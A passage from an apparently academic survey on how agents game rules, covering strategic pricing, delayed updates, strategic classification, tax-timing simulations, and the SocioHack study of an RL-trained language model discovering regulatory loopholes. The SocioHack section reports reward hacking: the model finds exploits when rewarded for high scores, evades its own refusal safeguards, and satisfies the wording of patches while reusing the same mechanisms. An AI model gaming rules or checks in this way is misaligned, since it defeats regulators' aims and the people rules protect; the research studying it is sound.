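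If the seller always charged random prices, even a fully patient buyer would answer honestly, and the seller would soon learn how the buyer's values were distributed. But once the announced algorithm uses those answers to set later prices, the buyer has a reason to distort them. A ministry that collects performance data to tighten targets faces the same problem.

The theorem covers one buyer who returns in every round. Amin and colleagues note that the incentive to lie disappears if each buyer appears only once and the price depends only on earlier buyers. A ministry could apply this idea by setting each ambulance service's target from the results of the others, provided that the services did not collude. Real bidders appear to exploit their influence where they have it. Amin and colleagues cite a study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found strategic bidding in search advertising auctions and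 a resulting loss of revenue.

### Delay as a remedy

A rule-maker can also weaken the link between today's conduct and tomorrow's rule by waiting before it responds. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) show this for a general class of games in which a rule-maker moves first and an agent responds. Suppose each version of the rule uses only results that are at least D rounds old. The agent's action today can then affect its future rewards only from D rounds ahead. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, those later rewards are together worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) today. The agent will not give up more than that now to influence the rule, so with a long enough delay it behaves almost as if only the present round counted.

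In the example with prices of 3, 6 and 9, refusing costs the buyer 4 now and gains it 6 in every period after the price changes. With a delay of D periods, refusing is profitable only if 6γᴰ/(1 − γ) exceeds 4, so a buyer with γ = 0.9 will stop refusing once the delay reaches 26 periods. The seller keeps charging 6 during the delay. With a truthful buyer, it therefore earns 3 less per period for 25 periods, or 75 less in total, than if it had raised the price to 9 at once. For a buyer with γ = 0.99, whose horizon is ten times as long, the delay has to be 499 periods, about nineteen times as long, and the seller's loss rises to 1,494.

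In general, a delay of H × ln(H/ε), rounded up, is sufficient, where H = 1/(1 − γ) and ε is the largest sacrifice the rule-maker will tolerate. No finite delay works at γ = 1, which is consistent with the theorem about complete patience. Even when γ is below 1, the agent may distort its conduct slightly, so the rule-maker needs a learning method that tolerates small errors.

A crude way to impose the delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy handles only every D-th round. This can multiply the seller's regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better with an algorithm that tests prices rarely and relies on earlier answers between tests. For a good of fixed value, the algorithm keeps a range that must contain the value and offers the midpoint once as a price. It discards part of the range based on the buyer's answer, leaving a margin in case the answer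 was a small lie, and then charges a price that should be safe until the next test.

The waits grow longer as the range narrows, because the seller needs more exact answers. The seller also loses less revenue in later waits, because the safe price gets closer to the buyer's value. Most of the loss comes early. At γ = 0.9 the first wait lasts 37 rounds, and the seller gives the good away throughout, since it doesn't yet know any positive price that the buyer will certainly accept. The total loss grows as log T + H log H, so the buyer's patience adds to the loss from learning instead of multiplying it.

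These calculations require the discount factor. A developer who trains an agent may know it, but a regulator has to guess how patient a firm is. For games in which a defender protects targets from an attacker, Haghtalab and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps a range of possible best defences. If the ranges do not overlap, the defender ignores the copies with the shortest delays until the remaining ranges do. The method works because a patient attacker can profit from misleading only the copies with short delays.

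Waiting discourages an agent from distorting its results, but it also slows the response to real change. These models leave out this further drawback because they assume that the agent's underlying preferences are fixed or vary around a stable pattern. If a new hospital opens or traffic gets worse, a target based on results from several years ago will be wrong even if every ambulance service has reported honestly.

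### How update speed decides who leads

An agent that ignores the future may still game the present rule. Delaying the institution's response removes the ambulance service's reason to hide how well it can perform, but the service can still start the clock late to collect this year's bonus. A faster institutional response is sometimes better for this kind of gaming.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, study rules that classify or score people who can alter their data. In their model, the side that updates less often becomes the leader, and the other side responds to it. If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers have time to find the messages that best evade it, so the provider should choose a filter with that response in mind. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages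 once a week, the spammers lead. Their success then depends on how the filter adapts to their messages, so they have to plan for the provider's reaction.

One of their models can describe a lender that predicts repayment from a single feature of each application. On honest data the best weight for this feature is 1, and applicants can inflate it by up to 2 units. If the lender updates slowly, applicants inflate the feature by the full 2 units whatever the weight. The lender's best weight is then 0.2, which leaves applicants with an undeserved gain of 0.4 in their predicted score.

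If the lender updates quickly, it fits the weight to whatever data the applicants supply. Inflating by μ lowers the weight to 1/(1 + μ²), so the gain is μ/(1 + μ²). This is largest at μ = 1, where the weight and the gain are both 0.5. When the applicants lead in this way, they inflate half as much and gain more than when the lender leads, and the lender's error, apart from unavoidable noise, falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

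This result depends on two unusual conditions. First, the lender's formula has no constant term. With one, the lender could subtract any inflation that is the same for everybody. Second, the model treats the applicants as one player. A single applicant among thousands has almost no effect on the next weight, and so has no reason to hold back for the benefit of the rest.

The first condition matters less in a second model, where only the people whom the rule should reject alter their data. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in this model neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, both sides did better in some settings when the agents led. In others, such as those that left agents little room to alter their data, it made no difference who led. The model still treats the population as a single player.

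Ride-hailing drivers are a human example of agents leading a rule that updates quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite fieldwork by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed that drivers occasionally agreed to switch off their apps together. The platform's algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers came back online to earn the higher fares. Each driver gave up a few minutes of income for better-paid trips, just as the patient buyer gives up a purchase for a lower price. The platform could defeat the tactic by waiting longer before raising fares, but it would then respond too slowly to real shortages.

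A rule-maker therefore has to know which kind of gaming it faces before it changes how fast it updates its rules. Slower updates help when agents distort their behavior to influence the next rule. Faster updates may help when agents exploit the current rule for gains that the next version would remove, but they also give a patient, coordinated group more chances to influence the rule.

### Moving income between tax years

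Patient agents can also profit from timing even when the rule stays the same. An annual income tax allows this because it treats each year separately and people can sometimes choose the year in which they earn.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train both the workers and the government of a simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins, and the more skilled builders earn more per house. Each simulation covers ten tax years. At the start of each year the government sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise a discounted reward that rises with their coins and falls with their labour.

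The workers with high incomes learned, without being programmed to do so, to move work and therefore income between years. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that the most skilled worker alternated between years of high and low income and so paid less tax than it would have on a steady income with the same average.

Whether it pays depends on how the tax rate changes as income rises. The table below compares two ways of earning 200 coins over two years under three invented tax schedules. Each schedule taxes the first 100 coins of a year's income at one rate and anything above that at another.

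| Rate on first 100 coins | Rate above 100 coins | Tax on 100 coins each year | Tax on 200 coins, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 80 | 50 |
| 25% | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 40% | 20 | 50 |

Bunching income into one year lowers total tax when rates fall with income, makes no difference under a flat rate, and raises total tax when rates rise with income. Rates rise with income in the simulation's US federal schedule, so a worker who earned 100 coins in each of two years would owe about 36 coins in total, while a worker who earned 200 in one year and nothing in the other would owe about 45.

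Tax rates can also rise over one range of income and fall over another. In the four-worker economy, the trained government set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates on the ranges just below and just above. A worker whose steady income would be near the top of the high-rate range can save tax by earning little in one year and well over 160 coins in the next. A worker with a steady income just below that range would pay more tax by bunching, because some income would move into the high-rate range. A tax office looking for this kind of gaming should therefore examine the range over which each taxpayer's income can realistically move.

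Zheng and colleagues measured the gaming by comparing the tax that workers paid with the tax they would have paid on a smoothed income. They found savings under some schedules but did not observe gaming under the federal one. This comparison alone is weak evidence of planning. Any variation in income saves tax when rates fall with income, even if it comes from a lucky find of wood. The measure would also show no gaming under rising rates, whatever the workers intended, because variation cannot save tax there. A better test would compare how much the same workers' incomes vary under falling and rising rates.

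The simulation also makes bunching unusually easy. A worker's reward depends on accumulated coins and labour, so a year without income causes no hardship in itself, and a year of very hard work is no more tiring per hour than an ordinary one. A person who pays rent every month would find the same pattern much harder to sustain. Taxing average income over several years would remove most of the advantage without forbidding any particular way of shifting income.

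Despite the gaming, the trained government did better than one using economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for the best tax rates in a single-period economy. With four workers, a measure of welfare that favours the poor was more than 8 per cent higher, and the product of equality and productivity was more than 12 per cent higher. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. A rule-maker trained alongside gaming agents can therefore still find a better rule, but these figures don't measure how much harm the gaming did. Measuring that would require a version of the economy in which workers could not shift income.

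Results were more mixed when people played a simplified version of the game for real money. A schedule learned from the AI workers achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula, and did better on the measure that favours the poor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. If workers could hide income or leave the country, for instance, a schedule that performed well in the simulation might perform badly.

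More recent simulations use language models. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set tax rates for simulated households and produced a better social outcome than the three other tax systems tested, including the Saez formula. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses language models as the workers. Each worker receives an invented biography and an income, then adjusts its labour to suit its preferences while a planner searches for better tax rates. These workers may already know from their training text that people defer bonuses or bring sales forward to save tax, whereas the workers in *The AI Economist* had to learn to time their income by trial and error. To test whether they use that knowledge, a researcher could let them carry work from one tax year to the next and compare how much their incomes vary under rising, flat and falling rates.

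## Finding loopholes, and closing them one at a time

The workers in these tax simulations can respond to a rule only through the actions researchers give them. A language model can read the rule and write a plan in ordinary prose, as a tax adviser would, so it can use gaps in the wording. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would find such gaps if training rewarded it for good results and nobody told it to look for loopholes.

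SocioHack is a set of 72 simulated rule systems. The 32 in its Historical subset are based on real regulations that people exploited and rule-makers later amended, with the amendments removed. They cover areas such as share trading by company insiders, drug patents, air fares and the salary cap in professional basketball. A plan counts as rediscovering a historical loophole if it exploits a gap that one of the removed amendments closed.

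The other 40 systems contain planted loopholes. For the 20 in the Synthetic subset, the researchers started from ten general types of loophole, such as keeping a reported figure just inside a limit, and had a language model write an institution around one or two of them. People then checked that each loophole could be found but was not obvious. The 20 in the Fictional subset keep the structure and numbers of the Synthetic ones but move them to invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance. This makes it harder for a model to rely on what it has read about real institutions.

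### One round of the experiment

The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the regulation, its task, the scoring criteria and all patches so far. It does not receive the list of actions that the simulator recognises or the description of what each action causes, so it can't just try combinations of them. In each of ten rounds it writes six plans. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies which listed actions a plan contains, works out their consequences from the hidden description, and adds up the points. In a simulated social network, for example, a plan earns a point for every thousand views and loses a hundred points if the account is suspended.

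A plan that breaks a patch receives no reward. Any other valid plan receives 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus a number between 0 and 1 for its rank within the round. Suppose the best score so far is 100, two of the six plans break a patch, and the other four score 140, 120, 90 and 60. If the ranks run evenly from 1 down to 0, those four receive 2, 1.67, 0.83 and 0.5. Training subtracts the average reward of all six plans, 0.83, from each plan's reward. It then makes plans like those that scored 140 and 120 more likely, doesn't change the likelihood of the one that scored 90, and makes the rest less likely.

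After each round, Gemini writes a patch against every successful exploit, and the model sees these patches in the next round. Repeating a plan that has already worked earns nothing.

The reward strongly favours new loopholes, although the instructions never mention them. Patches remove the plans that set earlier records, and the model gets a bonus for setting a new record. In the example, that bonus accounts for 0.5 of the 0.83 difference in reward between the plans that scored 120 and 90. A regulated firm also needs a new method after each amendment, but it gets no separate bonus from the market for beating its own record.

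### What training added

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that also produced 60 plans but left the model's weights unchanged. Sampling draws all 60 plans from the model without showing it any new patches. Iterative prompting shows it the growing list of patches. Evolutionary search keeps the best plans and uses a model to combine and alter them. The table gives each method's recall, the percentage of known amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited.

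| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning led on the Historical subset, where 90.85 per cent of its strategies matched a real amendment, compared with 84.34 per cent for sampling. If every system has ten known amendments, as the air-fare system does, the trained model found 196 of the 320 loopholes and sampling found 172. The untrained model could therefore find most of these loopholes when asked sixty times for a high-scoring plan.

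Training may not explain the whole difference. The first strategies that reinforcement learning found in each system matched 44.37 per cent of the amendments, compared with 31.87 per cent for iterative prompting. Both methods start with the same untrained model and the same rules, so they should do equally well in the first round. Either many first successes came after training had begun to change the model, or chance explains part of the lead.

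Reinforcement learning did not lead on the planted loopholes. It roughly tied with evolutionary search on the Synthetic subset and came 8.5 points behind sampling on the Fictional one. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these systems centers on a planted loophole, so there is less left to find once a method has discovered it. That could explain a tie, but not why training did worse than sampling. The Fictional systems differ from the Synthetic ones only in their wording, yet sampling's recall was more than 16 points higher on them, so recall seems to depend heavily on how a scenario is described.

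A transfer test gives better evidence that training teaches something general. The researchers trained a model only on the Historical subset, then tested its checkpoints on the planted loopholes. The best checkpoint beat direct training on each planted subset by more than 15 points, which also puts it ahead of every method in the table. Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the test results inflates this gain.

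Four other models with the same training found between 46.25 and 51.88 per cent of the historical loopholes. All four found fewer than sampling from the untrained Qwen model did. Without sampling results for each of the four, it is unclear how much the training contributed.

Excluding near-duplicates, 12.8 per cent of the trained model's historical strategies matched no amendment. Liu and colleagues use this share to measure novelty, though a useless strategy would also match no amendment. They acknowledge that unmatched strategies need a separate feasibility check.

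### Discovery or memory

The model may have read about the historical loopholes before it found them, because the cases came from news reports, forums and policy documents, which are also common sources of training text. In the air-fare system, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments, but an experienced traveller could have compiled much the same list from published advice.

The most striking case is the drug-patent system, which reproduces an early version of the Hatch–Waxman Act, the law governing when cheaper generic copies of a medicine can enter the US market. The first patch stopped patent holders from obtaining repeated 30-month delays to a generic's approval, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited settlements in which a patent holder pays a competitor to enter the market later, a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches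 restricted the extra protection that firms gain by reformulating old medicines. By 2026 Congress had considered such limits but not enacted them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model replayed the history of reform and then continued beyond it, though they call the matching order a tendency rather than a guarantee. Two enacted reforms can appear in only two orders, so chance would produce the right one half the time. Adding the proposed reforms reduces that to one in six, but this is a single system, which the researchers chose as a case study. The proposals were also public, and Gemini wrote the patches, so the patches may resemble real reforms because of Gemini's training text, even if Qwen found the loopholes itself. A cleaner test would use a regulation whose loophole became public only after both models were trained.

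Gemini also decides whether a plan matches an amendment. Human annotators agreed with 93 of 100 of these decisions, after a third person settled the cases where the first two disagreed. Every reward in training depends on how the simulator interprets plans, and these interpretations were less reliable. In a sample of 64 plans, the simulator recorded at least one action for 46, and both annotators accepted its interpretation for only 34 of those 46.

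To check whether the model had merely learned to fit its plans to the simulator's scoring, the researchers asked it which of two plans would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. This suggests it had not, but the result is not conclusive, because training can fit a model's plans to a scorer even if the model cannot predict the scores when asked.

Each plan is a single piece of text that earns its reward immediately, so the model has no reason to save a good loophole for later. The long horizon comes from the repeated rounds of training. A patient firm that expects a patch might use its best loophole sparingly or hide it. Real rule-makers also take time to discover an exploit, whereas SocioHack patches every successful one immediately.

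### Heavier penalties and other defences

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by values from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed the total share of loopholes the model found. This is expected because the penalties apply to outcomes such as a suspended account, which a good loophole avoids. The reward also depends mainly on a plan's rank, so a penalty twenty times as large has little effect unless it changes the order of the plans. The experiment still shows why a higher fine may fail to deter conduct it does not cover.

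They also tried to limit loophole search by changing the training itself, using three historical systems: insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall without any defence was 0.70. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's text is, reduced recall the most, to 0.57. Recall rose fairly steadily with temperature, to 0.80 at the highest setting, so the effect is probably real. But less random text also contains fewer new ideas, including legitimate ones. Three other changes, which were keeping the model close to its original version, encouraging varied output and periodically resetting the trained weights, gave averages between 0.63 and 0.73. Their differences from 0.70 may be due to chance.

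The model's own safeguards did little. It often refused when a prompt told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when the prompt asked for a high score. A filter that looks for harmful requests would miss the plans produced this way, because asking for a high score is harmless. When the researchers asked the model to criticise the loopholes it had found, it flagged 37 per cent as exploitative. It did well when a plan openly raised legal or ethical issues and poorly when the problem lay in an ambiguous procedure or in the interaction of several institutions. A developer would also need to know how often the model flags innocent plans to judge whether this self-criticism is useful.

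### A hundred rounds of patches

For five historical systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The table counts rounds from zero.

| System | Loopholes found | Patches | Round with best score | Plans that passed in last round | Known amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
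| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and loophole search never reach a stable state, because many patches forbid the visible form of an exploit and leave its mechanism intact. Later plans for drug patents and credit cards complied with the wording of the patches but used the same mechanisms as before.

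The ambulance service could do the same after the patch to its clock. It still controls when timing starts, so it could take longer to answer calls. If the ministry had the telephone exchange record when each call first rang, the service would lose that control, and the ministry wouldn't have to list every possible delay. The patches in SocioHack tend to be the narrower kind, partly because a language model writes each one in response to a particular exploit. A skilled legislative drafter might write better ones.

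A count of loopholes is also a poor measure of how much an agent still gains from them. Suppose the service has three ways to inflate its results, worth £60,000, £55,000 and £20,000 a year, and can use only one at a time. Closing the most valuable one costs it only £5,000 a year, because it switches to the next. Closing that one too costs it another £35,000. Patching can therefore look useless for some time and then start to work. If the service could use all three methods at once, each patch would remove the full value of the method it closes.

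In three of the five long runs, the best score came within the first thirteen rounds. For airline tickets, it came in the opening round, before training had produced any patches. This suggests that patches reduced what the model could gain but didn't stop it from finding new exploits. In government purchasing, however, the best score did not come until halfway through the run. The scores measure the agent's gain, not the damage to the rule's aim, so a loophole that earns the agent little can still do considerable harm.

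In four systems, none of the plans passed in the last round. The patches may have closed every loophole the model could reach, or the rules may have become so restrictive that they also blocked legitimate plans. Counting the legitimate plans that each patch forbids would help settle this.

Patches seem to have worked better against a model that did not learn. On the historical systems, showing the untrained model the growing list of patches lowered its recall from 53.75 to 42.81 per cent, while the trained model, which also saw patches, reached 61.25 per cent. This pattern did not hold for the planted loopholes. Patches made little difference to the untrained model on the Synthetic subset. They lowered its recall on the Fictional subset, but training recovered very little of that loss.

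Liu and colleagues also pooled the strategies from the different methods and closed the most common remaining loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived longer than those from evolutionary search, although the two sets needed about the same number of patches when considered separately. This may be because a patch against one evolutionary strategy often blocked others that only looked different.

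### Asking for loopholes directly

A rule-maker can ask a language model to find loopholes in its rules. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known strategies for reducing US tax, which took an expert at least nine hours per strategy. They then gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal of each strategy, but none of its steps. An expert graded the resulting plans from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview received full marks for 11 of the 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 for 7.

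One of the successful plans appeared to be new, since the researchers did not find it in court decisions, tax authority documents or other sources. But the models had substantial help, because each prompt contained the parts of the law that a known strategy depends on. The models did not have to find the few pages of a huge tax code that contained a gap.

Checking a plan proved harder to automate. The researchers changed one step in each known strategy so that it would certainly fail, then asked models whether the altered version was at least arguable. Claude 4 wrongly accepted 20 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, o3 accepted 12, and the older Llama 3.3 accepted 31. When models graded whole plans, their grades also agreed poorly with the expert's (rank correlations were 0.30 to 0.48 for the three newer models). A tax office using this method would have received 72 plans and still needed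 an expert to identify the 18 that fully worked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws. Some of these may also be false alarms, because the same model accepted almost all the broken tax strategies. The flagged passages are best treated as a list for a lawyer to read.

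A different approach translates the law into formal rules and lets simulated agents search for unusually profitable sequences of actions. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) used this approach to expose a loophole in one case study. A computer can check every step of a sequence against the formal rules, which avoids relying on a language model's vague judgements. The main obstacle is that language models do not yet translate the law well enough. The translation also fixes one interpretation of the law, so it may introduce gaps or hide existing ones.

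The most common category in the Greek study was vague wording, such as "reasonable timeframe" and "exceptional circumstances". These phrases can create loopholes, but legislators also use them deliberately, because an exact limit shows people how far they can go.

### Specific amendments or a general rule

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law allows. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. A patch adds a rule. A general anti-avoidance rule, despite its name, works as a standard, because it lets a tax authority or court disregard an arrangement that exploits a loophole.

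In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Suppose a precise definition of an ambulance's arrival costs £500,000 to create and £100 to apply in each dispute, while a duty to respond "promptly and competently" costs £50,000 to create and £1,000 to apply in each dispute. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 500 disputes.

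A tax rule can change how common a transaction is. David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, made this point in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). If a rule treats a rare transaction too generously, advisers will market it until it is common. The legislature then has to write detailed provisions for transactions that hardly anyone would otherwise have used. Weisbach therefore argued that a tax system made only of rules becomes more complicated than one that also has a standard against abuse. His argument is stronger for learning agents, because they can find rare cases more easily than human advisers can.

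One argument for patches is that people can read a specific amendment before they act, and one that applies only to future conduct doesn't punish anybody for doing what the law allowed at the time. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law's intended content when they can easily find out how it applies to them. Patches are also quick, because a ministry can forbid starting the clock late without agreeing on everything that good ambulance care requires. A computer can then check compliance from the telephone log. A single amendment usually takes little work to draft, although a long series may take a lot.

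US tax law shows what can go wrong with a general standard. In 1995 the Treasury issued a broad regulation against abuse of the tax rules for partnerships. Jellum (2015), in *Dodging the Taxman*, argues that the regulation is unconstitutional. In 2010 Congress wrote into statute the courts' economic substance doctrine, which, broadly, denies a tax benefit to a transaction that changes little apart from the taxpayer's tax bill. The remedy is one-sided, since the government can look behind the form of a transaction but taxpayers usually can't disown the form they chose.

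Courts have also applied these doctrines inconsistently. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, explains that the traditional tests weigh many facts of a case but ignore the statute at issue, though some judges consider the statute anyway. Choi proposes treating the doctrines as presumptions against abusive arrangements, which a taxpayer could rebut by showing that the statute's text or purpose allows the arrangement. This would give taxpayers somewhat better notice without requiring the legislature to foresee every scheme.

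In practice, the two approaches overlap. Temple Law School's *Tax is Not All Rules* argues that many tax provisions that sound like rules are really standards, and that treating them as standards resolves apparent inconsistencies in how courts apply them. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed law. Fifty patches make a rule more detailed, but its content is still set in advance, so an agent can still search it for gaps before acting.

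A standard needs someone competent to apply it, which is a serious problem for a platform or AI developer that has to judge millions of actions. Language models are an obvious candidate, but when *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested several on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, none wrote a consistent and logically sound judgment based on the right provisions. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some cited laws that do not exist. The models scored very well on style, so a developer who only skimmed their judgments could easily overrate them.

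A learning agent can game even a good adjudicator. If training rewards whatever the adjudicator accepts, approval becomes a proxy for the standard's purpose, and the agent may learn which arguments succeed instead of what that purpose is. But an adjudicator can reject an exploit the first time it appears, while a published rule must first be amended.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a list that combines some advantages of both approaches. It names types of transaction that the IRS considers abusive, which gives taxpayers notice, but omits the details someone would need to carry out a scheme. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took 29 of their 36 strategies from this list, and their experts spent much of their time supplying the missing steps. They have publicly released only five of the completed strategies but have shared all 36 with IRS researchers. An ordinary patch can reveal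 more than this list does, because its wording shows other agents where the gap was and may suggest where to look next.

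## Feedback loops between agents and the rules that judge them

Institutions patch a rule in response to a particular exploit, but most also revise their rules routinely. A lender refits its credit score to last year's repayments, and a ministry moves its targets to match recent results. The old rule helped produce those results, so each revision is based partly on the effects of the one before. This feedback loop can move a rule away from its aim even if everyone is honest.

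Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist, argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so makes the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applies this debate to machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic attracts drivers, which makes the forecast wrong.

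### Resetting a target every year

Suppose the health ministry tells each ambulance crew how many calls to handle in a week, and every year resets the target to the previous year's average. Each crew handles 10 calls a week plus a fixed amount, called the response, for every call in the target. Unlike the services in the ratchet effect, crews don't hold back to keep next year's target low.

| Response | First target | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
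|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |

With a response of 0.5, the distance from 20 halves every year. With a response of 1.2, which could arise if the ministry paid a bonus for beating the target by a wide margin, each increase in the target produces a larger increase in the average. If no crew can handle more than 60 calls, the target stops rising at 60. Simon's argument guarantees that some such resting point exists, but not that anyone would want it, and at this one every crew is exhausted.

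In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to prediction rules in general. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the theory starts from how strongly the data respond to the rule. The data have sensitivity ε if changing the rule's numbers by a distance *d* never shifts the data by more than ε × *d*. The shift is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to individual results that would turn the old data into the new. If raising the target by two calls makes every crew handle one more call, ε is 0.5.

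The theorem also depends on the loss, the penalty that the rule-maker assigns to errors. Let *c* be the least curvature of the loss as the rule changes, and let *b* be the most that its slope can change when the data move by one unit. If ε is less than *c*/*b*, repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule, and each round multiplies the distance to that rule by at most ε*b*/*c*. For squared error in the target example, *b* equals *c*, so refitting converges if the response is below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the target with a response of 1.2 also stops changing once crews reach their limit.

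Crews might instead work less when a target looks out of reach. Suppose they handle 10 calls minus 1.2 for every call in the target. If the ministry resets the target to the latest average each year, a target of 5 moves to 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, swinging more widely each time. The ministry can stop the swings by moving the target only halfway to the latest average, which brings it to about 4.55 within two years. Moving halfway only slows the target's climb when crews handle 1.2 more calls for each call added to the target.

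The rule-maker must also decide how much data to collect before each revision. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that revising after every observation works well when the rule has a weak effect on the data, but that collecting larger batches converges faster when the effect is strong. This reason for waiting applies even when agents ignore the future, unlike the delayed updates discussed earlier, which are a defence against patient agents.

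### Stable rules and best rules

A rule is stable if refitting it to the data it produces leaves it unchanged. A stable rule may not be the best rule, which is the one with the smallest loss after people have responded to it.

Suppose the response is again 0.5, but higher targets also make crews' results more uneven, so that their variance equals the target. The ministry wants the target to predict each crew's result with the smallest average squared error. At a target of 20, crews average 20 and the error is 20, all of it from variance. At a target of 18, crews average 19. The target misses that average by 1, which adds 1 to the error, but the variance is only 18, so the error falls to 19.

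The ministry can't discover this from the data it has. A target of 18 looks worse when judged on the results collected at 20, with an error of 24. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the rule that produced them. They also distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting present conditions better, from steering, which reduces it by moving people into conditions where prediction is easier. Lowering the target from 20 to 18 worsens the fit to present conditions by 4 but reduces the error by 5 through steering. Steering is harmless here, but a platform could also reduce its errors by narrowing its users' tastes.

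Low error doesn't show that a rule serves its aim either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated to the outcomes it causes while having the largest possible loss. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the people to whom it gives a 70 per cent chance of success do succeed. Suppose a school's pupils always pass at exactly the rate it announces. Every announcement is then calibrated. Announcing 50 per cent produces the largest squared error for individual pupils, an average of 0.25, while announcing 0 or 100 per cent produces none. Accuracy alone therefore gives the school no reason to prefer the announcement that makes everyone pass to the one that makes everyone fail.

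### When people respond to a published test

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a version of this problem in which people deliberately change their data. One player, Jury, publishes a test, and another, Contestant, can then spend money or effort to alter the features it examines. Contestant wants a favourable result while spending little, and Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. This is a special case of performative prediction in which the data change because people game the test.

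In an invented example, a lender wants to accept applicants whose honest credit score is at least 50. A loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs £100 to fake, so applicants will add up to 10 points if that gets them accepted. With a pass mark of 50, everyone with an honest score of 40 or more gets a loan. The lender then sees that applicants who scored exactly 50 seldom repay and raises the pass mark slightly, and applicants inflate their scores further to meet it.

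If honest scores are evenly spread, and the lender raises the pass mark only as far as the latest data justify, it stops at 55. Applicants who score exactly 55 then have honest scores between 45 and 55. Half of them repay, so rejecting them all would cause as many mistakes as accepting them all. The best pass mark is 60, which nobody with an honest score below 50 can reach. But at 60, qualified applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60 have to fake points to get loans.

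A lender that knows what cheating costs can choose 60 from the start. For a natural class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. They also showed that without such structure, finding the best test is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, roughly a test that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so many real tests may be easier to improve.

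### A loop in which nobody games anything

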